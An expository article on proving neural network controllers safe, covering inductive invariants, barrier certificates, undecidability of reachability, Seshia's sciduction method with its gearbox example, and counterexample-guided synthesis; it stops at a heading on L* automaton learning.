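# Proving Neural Network Controllers Safe with Structure Hypotheses, Learning from Examples and Deductive Checks

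## What it means to prove a controller safe, and why it is hard

A controller is the rule that sets a machine's next action many times a second, such as how hard a car brakes or how fast each rotor of a drone turns. Engineers traditionally wrote this rule as a formula, but increasingly they train a neural network instead, often by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Testing gives no such guarantee either, because a safety proof must cover infinitely many starting states and each test run covers only one.

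It is hard to prove directly that a neural network controller is safe. One family of methods instead assumes that the controller, or the proof of its safety, has some restricted form. A learning algorithm uses examples to propose a candidate of that form, and a solver then checks the candidate.

### The closed loop and the safety property

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it with a mathematical model. In discrete time, the model is a function f that takes the current state x (position and speed, for example) and an action u, and returns the state one step later. The controller, also called the policy, is a function π from states to actions. A safety proof is about the closed loop that the model and controller form together. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this loop as a single function,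 g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

Real plants move continuously, but a discrete model fits them because a digital controller typically computes an action at fixed intervals and holds it until the next update. A proof for a continuous plant must also cover the states the plant passes through between updates, and Kresse and colleagues compute a separate enclosure for those.

The problem also specifies two sets of states: the initial set, where a run may begin, and the unsafe set, which contains collisions and other failures. The safety property requires that no run from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. Whether some run violates this property is a reachability question. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) ask whether there is an initial state and a number of steps k such that k applications of g lead to an unsafe state. Finding one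 such run disproves safety, but checking any finite number of harmless runs is not enough to prove it.

Here is a loop small enough to work through by hand. The plant is x' = 1.1x + u, where x is one number and x' is its value a step later. With no control the state grows by ten per cent a step. The controller is a network of two neurons that use the common activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

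u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

Runs start with |x| at most 1, and states with |x| greater than 2 are unsafe. Without the controller, a run from x = 1 would pass 2 at the eighth step. In the controller, only the first neuron is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative, and in both cases u = −0.5x. The loop therefore reduces to x' = 0.6x, and every run shrinks towards zero. A network with hundreds of neurons rarely simplifies this much, but the form of the proof stays the same.

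### Inductive invariants and barrier certificates

The property speaks of unlimited time, so the natural tool is induction. An inductive invariant is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

- S contains every initial state.
- S contains no unsafe state.
- S is closed under one step: if x is in S, then g(x) is in S.

A run that begins in S never leaves it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This reduces a claim about infinitely long runs to a claim about a single application of g to every state in S. In the small loop, the set |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant. It equals the initial set, it lies well within the bound of 2, and |x| ≤ 1 gives |0.6x| ≤ 0.6, so one step stays in the set.

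Closure matters most here, because a state can be safe now and still lead unavoidably to an unsafe one. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already too fast for braking to prevent a later collision. The same thing happens in the small plant if its actuator can push with a force of at most 0.1. From x = 1.5, the best available action leads to 1.65 − 0.1 = 1.55, x keeps rising, and the eighth step passes 2 whatever the controller does. In this version of the plant, every state beyond |x| = 1 eventually reaches the unsafe set, which begins at 2, so no invariant can include any of these states.

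A set can fail the closure condition even when the loop is safe. For the original loop, the set made of the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.9 to 2 contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, but 1.9 maps to 1.14, which is in neither interval. This failure rules out the candidate set but doesn't show whether the loop is safe.

Arbitrary sets are awkward to search through, so researchers often look for a function that encodes one. In the definition of Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, a barrier certificate is a real-valued function B on the states such that

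- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, and
- B(g(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) accordingly describes a barrier certificate as a "functional inductive invariant". For the small loop B(x) = x² − 1 will do. It is at most 0 on the initial set and above 3 on the unsafe set, and one step changes it by 0.36x² − x² = −0.64x², which is never positive. (A Lyapunov function, a close relative, falls along every trajectory and proves convergence to a target state.)

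The conditions placed on B vary, and the differences matter once a program has to find B. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) requires that if B is below a threshold at one step, it is below the same threshold at the next, which is weaker than requiring that B never rise. The paper also allows a K-inductive version, adapted from hardware and software verification, in which B has to be below the threshold at a state only if it was below it at the previous K states. In exchange, B must be below the threshold at the first K states of every run. With K = 2, the two-piece set above becomes acceptable, because a state between 1.9 and 2 leaves the set at the next step and so never provides the two successive states in the set that would trigger the condition.

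In discrete time, every safe loop has a certificate. Murali and colleagues prove this by setting B to 0 on every state that some run can reach and to 1 everywhere else. The successor of a reachable state is reachable, so B never rises. This function can't be used in practice, because evaluating it requires the set of reachable states, and the proof is meant to establish that this set contains no unsafe state. Since a certificate always exists, the difficulty lies in finding one. A search limited to, say, quadratic polynomials may miss every certificate of a safe loop.

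### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if everything it certifies as safe is safe. It is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. A method must be sound for its results to count as proofs, but most practical methods give up some completeness.

SMT solvers and neural network verifiers do much of the checking. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution and, if so, returns one. To check closure in the small loop, one would use an SMT solver to search for an x with |x| ≤ 1 and |g(x)| > 1. If the solver shows that none exists, the proof is complete. A neural network verifier tries to prove or refute a given inequality over a whole region of inputs. It does this by computing guaranteed bounds on the output of a network, or of a larger expression that contains the network, over that region. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe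 returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

A verifier can return "unknown" even for an easy loop. Consider a crude interval calculation. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the worst cases puts x' between −1.6 and 1.6. Repeating the calculation for the next step gives −2.56 to 2.56, which overlaps the unsafe set, so the method fails to prove safety even though the loop is safe. The method is sound because its ranges contain every state the loop can reach, but they are far too wide because it treats x and u as independent, ignoring that u always pushes against x. Practical verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes such ranges layer by layer, usually in forms that keep more of the dependence between x and u.

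### Why a direct proof is hard

Much work on neural network verification concerns the network by itself. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguish this from work on the whole system, in which the network interacts with a plant. Even the narrower problem is computationally hard. For a ReLU network, deciding whether some input in a region with flat faces produces an output in another such region is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely quickly with the size of the network.

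Even a positive answer to a query about the network alone does not show that the loop is safe. The two-neuron network provably outputs u = −0.5x. On the plant x' = 1.1x + u this makes the loop safe. On the plant x' = 1.6x + u the same network yields x' = 1.1x, and a run from x = 1 leaves the safe region at the eighth step. Every true statement about the network alone holds in both cases, so none of them can distinguish the safe loop from the unsafe one. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer make the general point that analyses of the network alone cannot justify safety. They still use such queries, but derive them from a separate proof about the plant, which establishes which actions are safe in which states. The verifier then has to show only that the network always chooses one of these actions. This approach is attractive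 where the plant proof already exists, as in airborne collision avoidance.

An alternative is to follow the loop forward from the initial set. Each step computes a set that contains all successors of the previous set and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. If there is no overlap for H steps, the loop is safe for H steps. Teuber and colleagues object that in practice this horizon tends to be seconds rather than minutes or hours, while a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is.

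The forward computation can sometimes give a guarantee beyond its time limit. If the newly computed set lies inside the previous one, no new states can appear later, so the computation has in effect found an inductive invariant, and Kresse and colleagues then certify the controller for all time. With exact arithmetic, this happens after one step of the small loop, since the interval from −1 to 1 maps to the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. With the crude intervals it never happens, because each range is 1.6 times as wide as the last. In their case studies of larger systems, Teuber and colleagues found that approximation errors likewise kept the existing closed-loop tools from giving any guarantee over unlimited time.

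Better tools can reduce approximation error, but reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. This means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and co-authors for this, and Seshia's *Sciduction* (2012) names hybrid systems with nonlinear dynamics as a case where verification can be undecidable.

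Schilling and Zimmermann proved that the problem remains even when the plant is so simple that the new state is just the network's output. They build the network to imitate a two-counter machine, a program of numbered lines that can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. By a classical result, no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever stops. The state of the loop consists of the current line number and the two counters, one pass through the network executes one line, and the target set contains the states whose line number is that of the stop instruction. An algorithm that decided reachability for these loops would therefore decide whether every such program stops, so no such algorithm exists.

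The theorem holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, ReLU hidden neurons and integer weights, when there is a single initial state and the target fixes one output to a constant. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs may grow with the program. The construction requires an unlimited number of steps and counters that can grow without bound in exact arithmetic. Bounding the values alone would probably not make the problem decidable, since an older undecidability result by Siegelmann and Sontag uses neurons whose output cannot exceed 1.

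The problem is easier for a fixed number of steps. A ReLU network maps a region with flat faces to finitely many such regions, so for this plant, and for piecewise-linear plants generally, a program can compute exactly where the loop may be after each step. Schilling and Zimmermann prove a somewhat more general version with automata. A program that keeps computing further steps will eventually find an unsafe run if there is one, but on a safe loop it may run forever without proving safety.

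The theorem rules out a method that works for every loop, but it doesn't show that a typical trained controller is hard to verify, because the loops in its proof are very different from a drone's control loop. The two-neuron loop took one line to prove safe, but only because the invariant |x| ≤ 1 was already known. Seshia observes that such inputs are missing from the usual picture of verification, which takes in a system, an environment and a property and returns a yes or no. People often have to supply the invariant, or at least its general form, and finding it is a synthesis task within the verification task.

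Once a candidate is available, only a single step of the loop remains to be checked. This check is decidable, though it can be slow, if the network is piecewise linear, the plant is linear and the candidate is a region with flat faces. Finding a candidate is easy in one dimension, where any interval |x| ≤ c with c between 1 and 2 would have worked. It is harder in higher dimensions. With twelve state variables, a grid of only ten cells per variable has a trillion cells. Alavi and colleagues note that the classical ways of constructing barrier certificates often need an explicit model or restrictive dynamics, and scale poorly with dimension. A learning algorithm can instead propose a candidate from a limited number of sampled states and runs, although methods that depend on dense sampling can also need exponentially many samples as the dimension grows. The proposed candidate can be wrong,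 as long as a sound check follows.

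## The three parts of the method and the condition on its guarantee

Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named this pattern sciduction, short for "structure-constrained induction and deduction". His position paper defines the method's parts and what it must guarantee, then works through three applications: software running time, the reconstruction of deliberately obscured programs, and an automatic gearbox's shifting rules. It does not cover neural network controllers, and most later work on them does not use its terms. The definitions are still useful for that work because they show exactly which guarantee is lost when an assumption is false.

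"Induction" has two meanings in this area. An inductive invariant is proved by mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction and gives certainty. The induction in sciduction is the everyday kind, which infers a general rule from particular cases and can be wrong.

### Hypothesis, learner and checker

An instance of sciduction consists of a structure hypothesis H, a learner I and a checker D. Seshia calls the last two the "inductive inference engine" and the "deductive engine". Together they produce what he calls an artifact, which can be a controller, a program, an invariant or a piece of any of these.

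A small lecture example in *Formal Inductive Synthesis* (Seshia, 2016) shows the division of labour. Two integers x and y both start at 1, and every step replaces each of them with their sum. The goal is to prove that y never falls below 1. The condition y ≥ 1 is not an inductive invariant, because a step from x = −5 and y = 1 gives y = −4, even though no run reaches x = −5. Adding the condition x ≥ 1 makes the invariant inductive and completes the proof.

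To find that condition automatically, one can take as H the assumption that the invariant is a combination of simple linear inequalities in x and y. The learner runs the system for a few steps, records the states (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (8, 8), and keeps the inequalities that hold in all of them. These include x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, but also x ≤ 8, which holds only because the run stopped early. The checker, an SMT solver, rejects x ≤ 8 because (8, 8) leads to (16, 16), and accepts x ≥ 1 together with y ≥ 1.

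H defines a subclass C_H of C_S, the class of all possible solutions. Seshia allows the two classes to be equal but argues for making C_H strictly smaller, because a smaller class is quicker to search and a learner with no prior assumption has no basis for generalizing beyond its examples. The lecture illustrates the second point with the pairs (0, 42), (1, 43) and (2, 45). Both y ≥ x + 42 and y ≥ x hold for all three, so the learner needs a further assumption, such as a preference for the simplest rule, to choose between them.

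The learner can be any algorithm that learns from examples. Seshia expects that it will typically choose its own examples and get their labels from an oracle, which may be a deductive procedure, a run of a model on one input, or a person.

The checker has to be "lightweight", meaning that its task must be easier than the original problem. In theoretical terms, at least one of these conditions must hold:

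- D solves a strict special case of the original problem.
- The original problem is decidable and D is asymptotically faster. If the best known algorithm for the original problem takes time O(T(n)) on inputs of size n, D takes o(T(n)), so its running time divided by T(n) tends to zero as n grows.
- The original problem is undecidable and D solves a decidable one.

Invariant search for a neural network controller can meet the last condition, because safety over unlimited time is undecidable but the one-step check of a candidate invariant can be decidable. Seshia also accepts problems for D that are only easier to solve in practice, but he calls this standard fuzzier and prefers the theoretical conditions where they apply.

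### Validity and conditional soundness

A structure hypothesis is valid if restricting the search to C_H never removes the last solution. With Ψ for the specification that the artifact must meet, Seshia writes this as

(∃c ∈ C_S. c ⊨ Ψ) ⇒ (∃c ∈ C_H. c ⊨ Ψ)

or in words: if anything meets the specification, something in the restricted class does too. Take the two-neuron loop x' = 0.6x, with runs starting in |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states beyond |x| = 2, and let H say that the invariant is an interval |x| ≤ c. This hypothesis is valid, since c = 1 works. If H also requires c to be a multiple of 3, it is invalid, because c = 0 leaves out initial states and c = 3 lets in unsafe ones. The loop is exactly as safe as before.

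Because the definition is an implication, a hypothesis also counts as valid when no solution exists. For example, the same plant without its controller is unsafe and has no invariant, so every hypothesis about the invariant's form is valid. A valid hypothesis therefore does not guarantee a solution, and a sound method must be able to report that it found none.

Seshia's central requirement is conditional soundness: if H is valid, the procedure P must be sound.

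valid(H) ⇒ sound(P)

Each procedure needs its own proof of this implication, because the hypothesis only guarantees that a good candidate exists in the class, and the procedure may return a different one. Suppose a procedure runs the two-neuron loop from x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 and returns the smallest interval that contains every state reached. The hypothesis that some interval |x| ≤ c is an invariant holds, but the procedure returns |x| ≤ 0.5, which leaves out half of the initial set.

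Seshia uses the requirement to exclude some similar-looking methods. One constructs the inverse of a program by analyzing selected paths through it, and assumes that an inverse that is correct on those paths is correct on all paths. He does not count this as sciduction, since even a valid hypothesis would not guarantee a correct inverse. He calls procedures without the conditional guarantee heuristic and adds that they can still be extremely useful.

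### The automatic gearbox

The gearbox is the application closest to a safety proof for a controller. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues first published the method behind it in *Synthesizing Switching Logic for Safety and Dwell-Time Requirements* (2010), and *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) gives the proofs and the details of the computation.

The gearbox has seven modes: neutral, and an accelerating and a decelerating version of each of three gears. Its state consists of the distance covered, θ, and the speed, ω. In gear i the speed rises at the rate η_i(ω) in the accelerating mode and falls at the same rate in the decelerating mode, where η_i is the efficiency of the gear:

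η_i(ω) = 0.99 exp(−(ω − a_i)²/64) + 0.01, with a_1 = 10, a_2 = 20 and a_3 = 30

Each gear works best at its own speed. The safety property requires the speed to stay between 0 and 60, and the efficiency to be at least 0.5 whenever the speed is 5 or more. The equations of motion are given. The unknowns are the guards, or the conditions under which the controller may shift, on the twelve transitions between modes.

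**The hypothesis** has two components. First, if safe guards exist, then safe guards exist that are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit on each variable and corners on a known grid. Second, once all the other guards of a mode are fixed as boxes, the states in which it is safe to enter that mode through the remaining transition also form a box on the grid.

**The learner** looks for the corners of this box by binary search. For example, the guard for shifting from first to second gear while accelerating starts as the range from 0 to 60. Given a speed labelled "safe", such as 20, and a lower one labelled "unsafe", such as 10, the learner queries the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. It repeats this until the safe and unsafe speeds are neighbouring grid points, and finds the upper corner in the same way. On a grid of 0.01, this takes about two dozen queries instead of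 six thousand.

**The checker** is a numerical simulator that labels each state. It must determine whether the gearbox, if it enters the mode in that state and follows the mode's equations, will visit only safe states until some exit guard becomes true. Seshia notes that even this problem is undecidable in general, so the simulator does not meet the decidability condition for a lightweight checker. But the problem can count as a strict special case of the original one, since it involves one mode, one starting state and no guards to find.

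Each label depends on the mode's exit guards, which are still shrinking. An outer loop therefore repeats the search for all guards until it reaches a fixed point, where a full round changes none of them. This is easier to follow in Jha's thermostat than in the gearbox. The room must stay between 18 and 20 degrees, and the heater can be off, warming up from 20 to 22 degrees, on, or cooling down again. All four guards initially allow room temperatures from 18 to 20 degrees.

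In the first round, the upper limit for starting the warm-up drops to 19.95. The warm-up takes 20 seconds and the room gains about 0.04 degrees in that time, so starting at 19.96 would take the room past 20. The limit for starting the cool-down drops to 19.95 for the same reason. The heater must therefore leave the "on" mode by 19.95, so in the second round the limit for entering that mode also drops to 19.95. In the third round, the warm-up must end by 19.95, so it must start by 19.90. The limits stay the same in the fourth round.

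Jha reports that the gearbox took six rounds and 83.6 seconds. The resulting guards allow a shift into first gear at speeds from 0 to 16.70, into second gear from 13.29 to 26.70 and into third gear from 23.29 to 36.70. A return to neutral requires a speed of 0 at a distance of 1,700.

These guards satisfy the safety property but allow some useless behaviour. In second gear, the guard for changing from acceleration to deceleration covers the same speeds as the guard for changing back, so the controller could alternate between the two without any time passing. To prevent this, Jha lets the designer require a minimum time in each mode. With a minimum of five seconds per gear, the shift from first to second gear has to happen by a speed of 23.42 instead of 26.70, because five seconds of acceleration from 23.42 bring the speed to 26.70.

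### Checking the second-gear guard by hand

The second-gear limits are simple enough to recompute. The efficiency is at least 0.5 when 0.99 exp(−(ω − 20)²/64) is at least 0.49, which means

(ω − 20)² ≤ 64 ln(0.99/0.49) ≈ 45.01

The speed must therefore lie within 6.709 of 20, or between about 13.291 and 26.709. Nothing narrows the range further, because an accelerating gearbox reaches the third-gear range at 23.29, before it leaves second gear's efficient range.

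The published upper limit of 26.70 is correct on a grid of 0.01. The published lower limit of 13.29 is slightly too low, because the efficiency there is about 0.4999. The right grid point is 13.30, where the efficiency is about 0.5009. The lower limit for third gear, 23.29, is too low by the same amount.

The error has no practical importance, because an accelerating gearbox that enters second gear at 13.29 passes the threshold about two thousandths of a second later. The program may also have used the correct figure and only rounded it for print. But the guarantee does not allow for even an error this small. Seshia states that the method is sound and complete if the hypothesis is valid and the simulator is "ideal", meaning that it always answers the reachability question correctly. An ideal simulator would have labelled 13.29 unsafe.

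A real simulator computes an approximate trajectory at a finite number of moments, so it can be wrong about a state very close to the limit or miss a brief violation between those moments. Requiring an efficiency of 0.51 during the search would allow for an error this small, but relying on such a margin requires a proven bound on the simulator's error. Jha acknowledges that simulation can make the method unsound and accepts this in order to handle complex nonlinear dynamics.

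The box hypothesis also needs an argument. Seshia reports that it is provable if every state variable changes monotonically within each mode (only rising or only falling) and the grid matches the precision with which the system records its variables.

A case with one variable shows why monotonicity helps. Suppose the speed keeps rising throughout a mode, the safe speeds form one interval, and the exit guard is a smaller interval inside it. A run that starts in the safe interval, below or inside the exit guard, can leave the mode before becoming unsafe. A run that starts above the exit guard never reaches it and eventually leaves the safe interval. The safe entry speeds therefore form a single interval, which a binary search can find.

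This argument requires the safe speeds of a mode to form one interval. The gearbox, taken literally, does not meet this condition because its efficiency requirement applies only from speed 5 upwards. In second gear, speeds below 5 are therefore safe, speeds from 5 to 13.29 are unsafe, and speeds from 13.29 to 26.71 are safe again. For example, a shift from third gear into the decelerating mode of second gear is safe at speed 3, because the exit to first gear is already open, but unsafe at speed 10, because the efficiency is only 0.22. A binary search that found both 0 and 20 safe would accept every speed between them, including 10.

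The published guard excludes speed 10, so the search presumably started from a narrower range. The case still shows why the proof of soundness must account for the learner. The formal definition of validity requires only that a safe box exist, and one does, from 13.30 to 26.70. But the binary search also needs the safe states to have no gap, so the hypothesis includes the separate assumption about entry states.

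### When a false hypothesis costs completeness and when it costs soundness

In the search for an invariant, a false hypothesis can only prevent a proof. Suppose H allowed only bounds on y in the example with two integers. The only candidate that contains the initial state and implies the property would be y ≥ 1. The solver rejects it, so the search ends without a result even though the system is safe. The method is then no longer complete, but it is still sound, because the solver checks all the conditions on an invariant for every state, and these conditions imply safety however the learner found the candidate.

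Seshia makes this point about ABC, a tool for verifying digital circuits. ABC looks only for invariants of a few simple forms, such as "these two signals are always equal". It discards candidates that simulation shows to be false and uses a solver to try to prove the rest. If no suitable invariant has one of these forms, ABC may fail to verify a correct circuit, but it will not report that a faulty one is correct.

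For the gearbox, the simulator labels a few dozen speeds, and the method infers whether the thousands in between are safe from the hypothesis that the safe speeds form a box. No later step tests those inferences, so if the hypothesis is false, the method can return a guard that lets the gearbox shift at an unsafe speed and still report success. Seshia therefore says that anyone who cannot prove or reasonably assume the hypothesis, or cannot rely on the simulator, must formally verify the finished system separately. With that extra step, a false hypothesis can again make the method incomplete but not unsound.

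Reconstructing obscured programs carries the same risk. Malware writers often disguise their code, and the method recovers a readable version by treating the disguised program as a black box. H is the hypothesis that some loop-free combination of components from a given library is equivalent to that program. The learner uses an SMT solver to find two candidate programs that agree with every output seen so far but differ from each other on some new input. It runs the black box on that input, discards any candidate that gives a different output, and repeats this until all remaining candidates are equivalent. In one test, the method took less than half a second to reduce a convoluted program of loops and flags to two shifts and two additions that multiply a number by 45.

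If the library is sufficient, the surviving program is correct. But suppose the hidden program squares its input and the library can express only x and 2x. If the procedure picks 2 as the input to distinguish them, the black box returns 4, which rules out x. Only 2x is left, so the procedure returns it without trying 3, where the right answer is 9 but 2x gives 6. If it had started with 3, neither candidate would have matched, and it would have correctly reported that the library contains no solution. Seshia lists both outcomes as possible when the hypothesis is invalid.

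His timing tool, GameTime, shows the same effect in verifying that a program always finishes within a time τ on a given processor. The hypothesis is that each piece of the program takes a time that does not depend on the path through the program, plus a disturbance that may depend on the path but has a bounded average. The hypothesis also requires the slowest path to be slower than the others by a clear margin. GameTime measures a small set of paths, predicts the slowest one, runs it and compares the result with τ. For a routine with 256 paths, it found the true worst case after measuring nine.

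If the hypothesis holds, the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where a smaller δ requires more measurements. Seshia counts this probabilistic guarantee as a form of soundness. But δ accounts only for unlucky measurements, not for a false hypothesis. If some other path is slower than the predicted one, GameTime can approve a program that overruns its time limit, and more measurements of the same paths may not reveal the mistake.

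Researchers accept this risk because the full check is the hard part of these problems. The only specification for the obscured program is the program itself, and comparing a candidate with it on all inputs can take a great deal of computation. The timing problem lacks a reliable model of the processor, and reachability for the gearbox is undecidable in general. Seshia contrasts such cases with counterexample-guided synthesis, which calls a verifier in every round and so works best where verification is much easier than synthesis.

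The direction of the error also depends on what the method learns. Jha describes a version in which the learner looks for the unsafe states in a guard and removes an interval that covers them. If the unsafe states lie in separate pieces, the learner also removes the safe states between them. This may make the method miss a solution, but it does not make the guard unsafe. For second gear, the learner would remove every speed from 5 to 60, including the entire efficient range. However, a piece of the unsafe set can stay in the guard if no example falls into it.

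The same difference arises for a neural network controller. If the learner proposes an interval |x| ≤ c for the two-neuron loop and a solver checks it against the actual network, no choice of c can lead to a false certificate. But a method that evaluates the network at −1, 0 and 1 and assumes that its output follows straight lines between these points can certify an unsafe loop. The assumption is true for this network, since u = −0.5x, but another network could give the same three outputs and still produce u = 1.5 at x = 0.5. The next state would then be 0.55 + 1.5 = 2.05, which is unsafe.

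Testing the hypothesis is therefore important, but Seshia names the lack of a systematic and general way to do so as a limitation of the work up to 2012. Monotonicity supports the box hypothesis for some systems, but the choice of a component library relied on heuristics. Finding out whether a library was sufficient would require checking the resulting program against the original on all inputs, which is the difficult step the method was designed to avoid.

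## Learning a candidate from queries and counterexamples

The learner in the gearbox example chose which speeds to test based on the labels it already had. Computer scientists call this active learning. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes it as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle, and calls the general scheme oracle-guided inductive synthesis. The guarantees of such a procedure depend largely on the types of query the oracle can answer.

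### Queries, responses and convergence

In each round, the learner sends the oracle a query, receives a response and names its current candidate. It has no other access to the specification. The main types of query are these:

- A membership query contains one example, and the oracle labels it positive or negative. The gearbox simulator answered queries of this type.
- A witness query requests an example with a given label and leaves the choice to the oracle.
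- A counterexample query contains a candidate. The oracle returns an example on which the candidate fails, if it can find one. If it finds none, the candidate may still be wrong.
- A correctness query also contains a candidate, but the oracle must return a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so a "yes" is a proof. If only one target is correct, this is an equivalence query.
- A distinguishing-input query, the type used for obscured programs, requests a second candidate that fits all examples so far and an input that separates it from the current one.

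A simulator can answer a counterexample query by running the controller from many states until a run fails. A correctness query requires a solver or another sound checker.

Jha and Seshia say that a procedure solves the problem if, from some round onwards, its candidate is correct and never changes. Under this definition, which is standard in the theory of language learning, the learner need not recognise that it has finished. A safety proof requires that recognition, so in practice the last step has to be a correctness query with the answer "yes".

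Ordinary machine learning usually draws examples from a fixed collection or distribution, accepts some wrong labels and answers, and minimises an average loss. In formal synthesis, the result must meet the specification exactly, the engineer designs the oracle, and the learner is often a general-purpose solver instead of an algorithm made for one class of models. Exactness matters particularly for invariants. A classifier that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs may be excellent, but a set that fails the closure condition at 0.1 per cent of its states is not an invariant, and runs may leave it through those states.

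### Counterexample-guided synthesis step by step

The most widely used procedure of this kind is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. The learner picks a candidate from the restricted class that fits all stored examples. If there is none, the class contains no solution.
2. The checker searches for a state or run on which the candidate fails.
3. If the checker proves that there is none, the procedure returns the candidate.
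4. Otherwise the learner stores the counterexample and goes back to step 1.

The plant x' = 1.1x + u again serves as a small example. The controller is u = −a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x), where a and b can each be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5, giving 36 candidates. One step from any state with |x| ≤ 1 must end in a state with |x| ≤ 1, and the learner prefers small values of a and b.

The learner first proposes a = b = 0. The checker returns the state x = 1, which leads to 1.1. This state rules out all twelve candidates with a = 0 or a = 2.5. The learner then proposes a = 0.5 and b = 0, and the checker returns x = −1, which rules out eight more. The third candidate, a = b = 0.5, passes. It is the two-neuron controller from the beginning. The same loop can build neural certificates. To build them, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) combines training on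 samples with SMT queries.

With a finite class, CEGIS must terminate, because each counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that produced it. With an infinite class, it may run forever even when many candidates are correct. Suppose the controller is u = −kx, where k is any non-negative real number. The loop is then x' = (1.1 − k)x, and every k from 0.1 to 2.1 meets the requirement. The learner always proposes the smallest k that fits the stored examples. For k = 0, the checker might return x = 0.955, which leads to 1.05. The smallest k that handles this state is about 0.053. If each further counterexample lies halfway between the previous one and 1, the next proposals are about 0.077 and 0.089, and the sequence approaches 0.1 without reaching it, even though every counterexample is genuine and none repeats. If k had to be a multiple of 0.1, the second proposal would be k = 0.1, which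 meets the requirement.

A neural network's weights are stored as floating-point numbers, so there are finitely many candidates and the search is guaranteed to terminate. But there are so many candidates that this guarantee has no practical value.

### Which counterexamples the checker returns

A failed candidate usually has many counterexamples, and the checker's internal workings determine which one the learner sees. Jha and Seshia study whether this choice affects what a learner can find in an infinite class. They model examples as natural numbers, ordered by size, and the target as a set of these numbers. The learner also receives a stream of positive examples that eventually includes every member of the target.

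In this model, giving the learner the smallest counterexample rather than an arbitrary one does not expand what it can learn. A learner that receives the counterexample 40 can submit the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on to find the smallest one itself. This result concerns only whether the learner succeeds, and small counterexamples may still make it faster.

A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples reduces what can be learned, and a simulator that always stops after a set number of steps has such a limit. For example, without its controller, the plant takes eight steps to go from x = 1 to past x = 2, so a simulator that stops after seven steps does not reach the violation.

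Engineers also sometimes simulate a new design for as long as the longest run known to be good. In the model, this means that a counterexample must be smaller than the largest positive example so far. Suppose the target is either the set of all numbers or the set from 0 to n for some n. If it is the set from 0 to n, every number outside it is larger than every member, so this oracle never returns a counterexample, and the learner cannot rule out the set of all numbers. An unrestricted oracle settles the matter as soon as the learner proposes that set. (Jha and Seshia's own proof uses only the finite sets, which does not quite work, because a learner could identify those from positive examples by always naming the largest one seen.)

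An oracle with this restriction is strictly weaker if the learner can store everything. Jha and Seshia argue that such an oracle can sometimes help a learner with limited memory, because its responses depend on how large the earlier examples were and so give the learner information it has not stored.

### What a structure hypothesis saves, and what it can hide

Suppose a system has four state variables, each recorded as one of 1,024 values. This gives 1,024⁴ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. The learner must find which states are safe to start from, and a simulator can label any one state.

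If the safe states form a box and the learner already knows one of them, it can find the box by running the same binary search as for the gearbox in both directions from that state along each axis. Each face has at most 1,024 possible positions, so ten labels are enough to locate it. A four-dimensional box has eight faces, so the search takes about 80 labels. At one second per label, the search takes about 80 seconds, while labelling the whole grid would take about 35,000 years.

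The teaching dimension, a concept from learning theory, is the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher who knows the target needs in the worst case to rule out every other candidate. For the box, ten are enough: two opposite corners and one unsafe neighbour just beyond each face. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension when only one candidate is correct, so the 80 labels are within a factor of eight of the minimum. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong candidates, and choosing the fewest that together rule out all of them is the set cover problem, a standard hard problem.

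Now suppose the hypothesis is false. The box runs from 200 to 800 on each of the four axes, and the known safe state has the value 512 on all of them. Every state in the box is safe except those with values from 600 to 620 on every axis. The learner tests only states on lines through the known state parallel to the axes. At least three of the four values in each tested state are therefore 512, so the learner never tests an unsafe state in the box. It returns the whole box, including 21⁴ = 194,481 unsafe states, and more precise halving would not have helped.

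A sound checker can find the island by searching the returned box for an unsafe state. This kind of query helps most when the unsafe region is small. Suppose the box, which has about 130 billion states, contains either one unsafe state or none. A learner that relies on labels alone has to label every state to establish that there is none, so the teaching dimension is about 130 billion. A single correctness query is enough to decide between the two cases, because the checker returns either the unsafe state or a "yes". Jha and Seshia's lower bound therefore applies only to what labelled examples can establish by themselves, and doesn't account for the extra information in a sound checker's "yes".

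### Learning an automaton with L*

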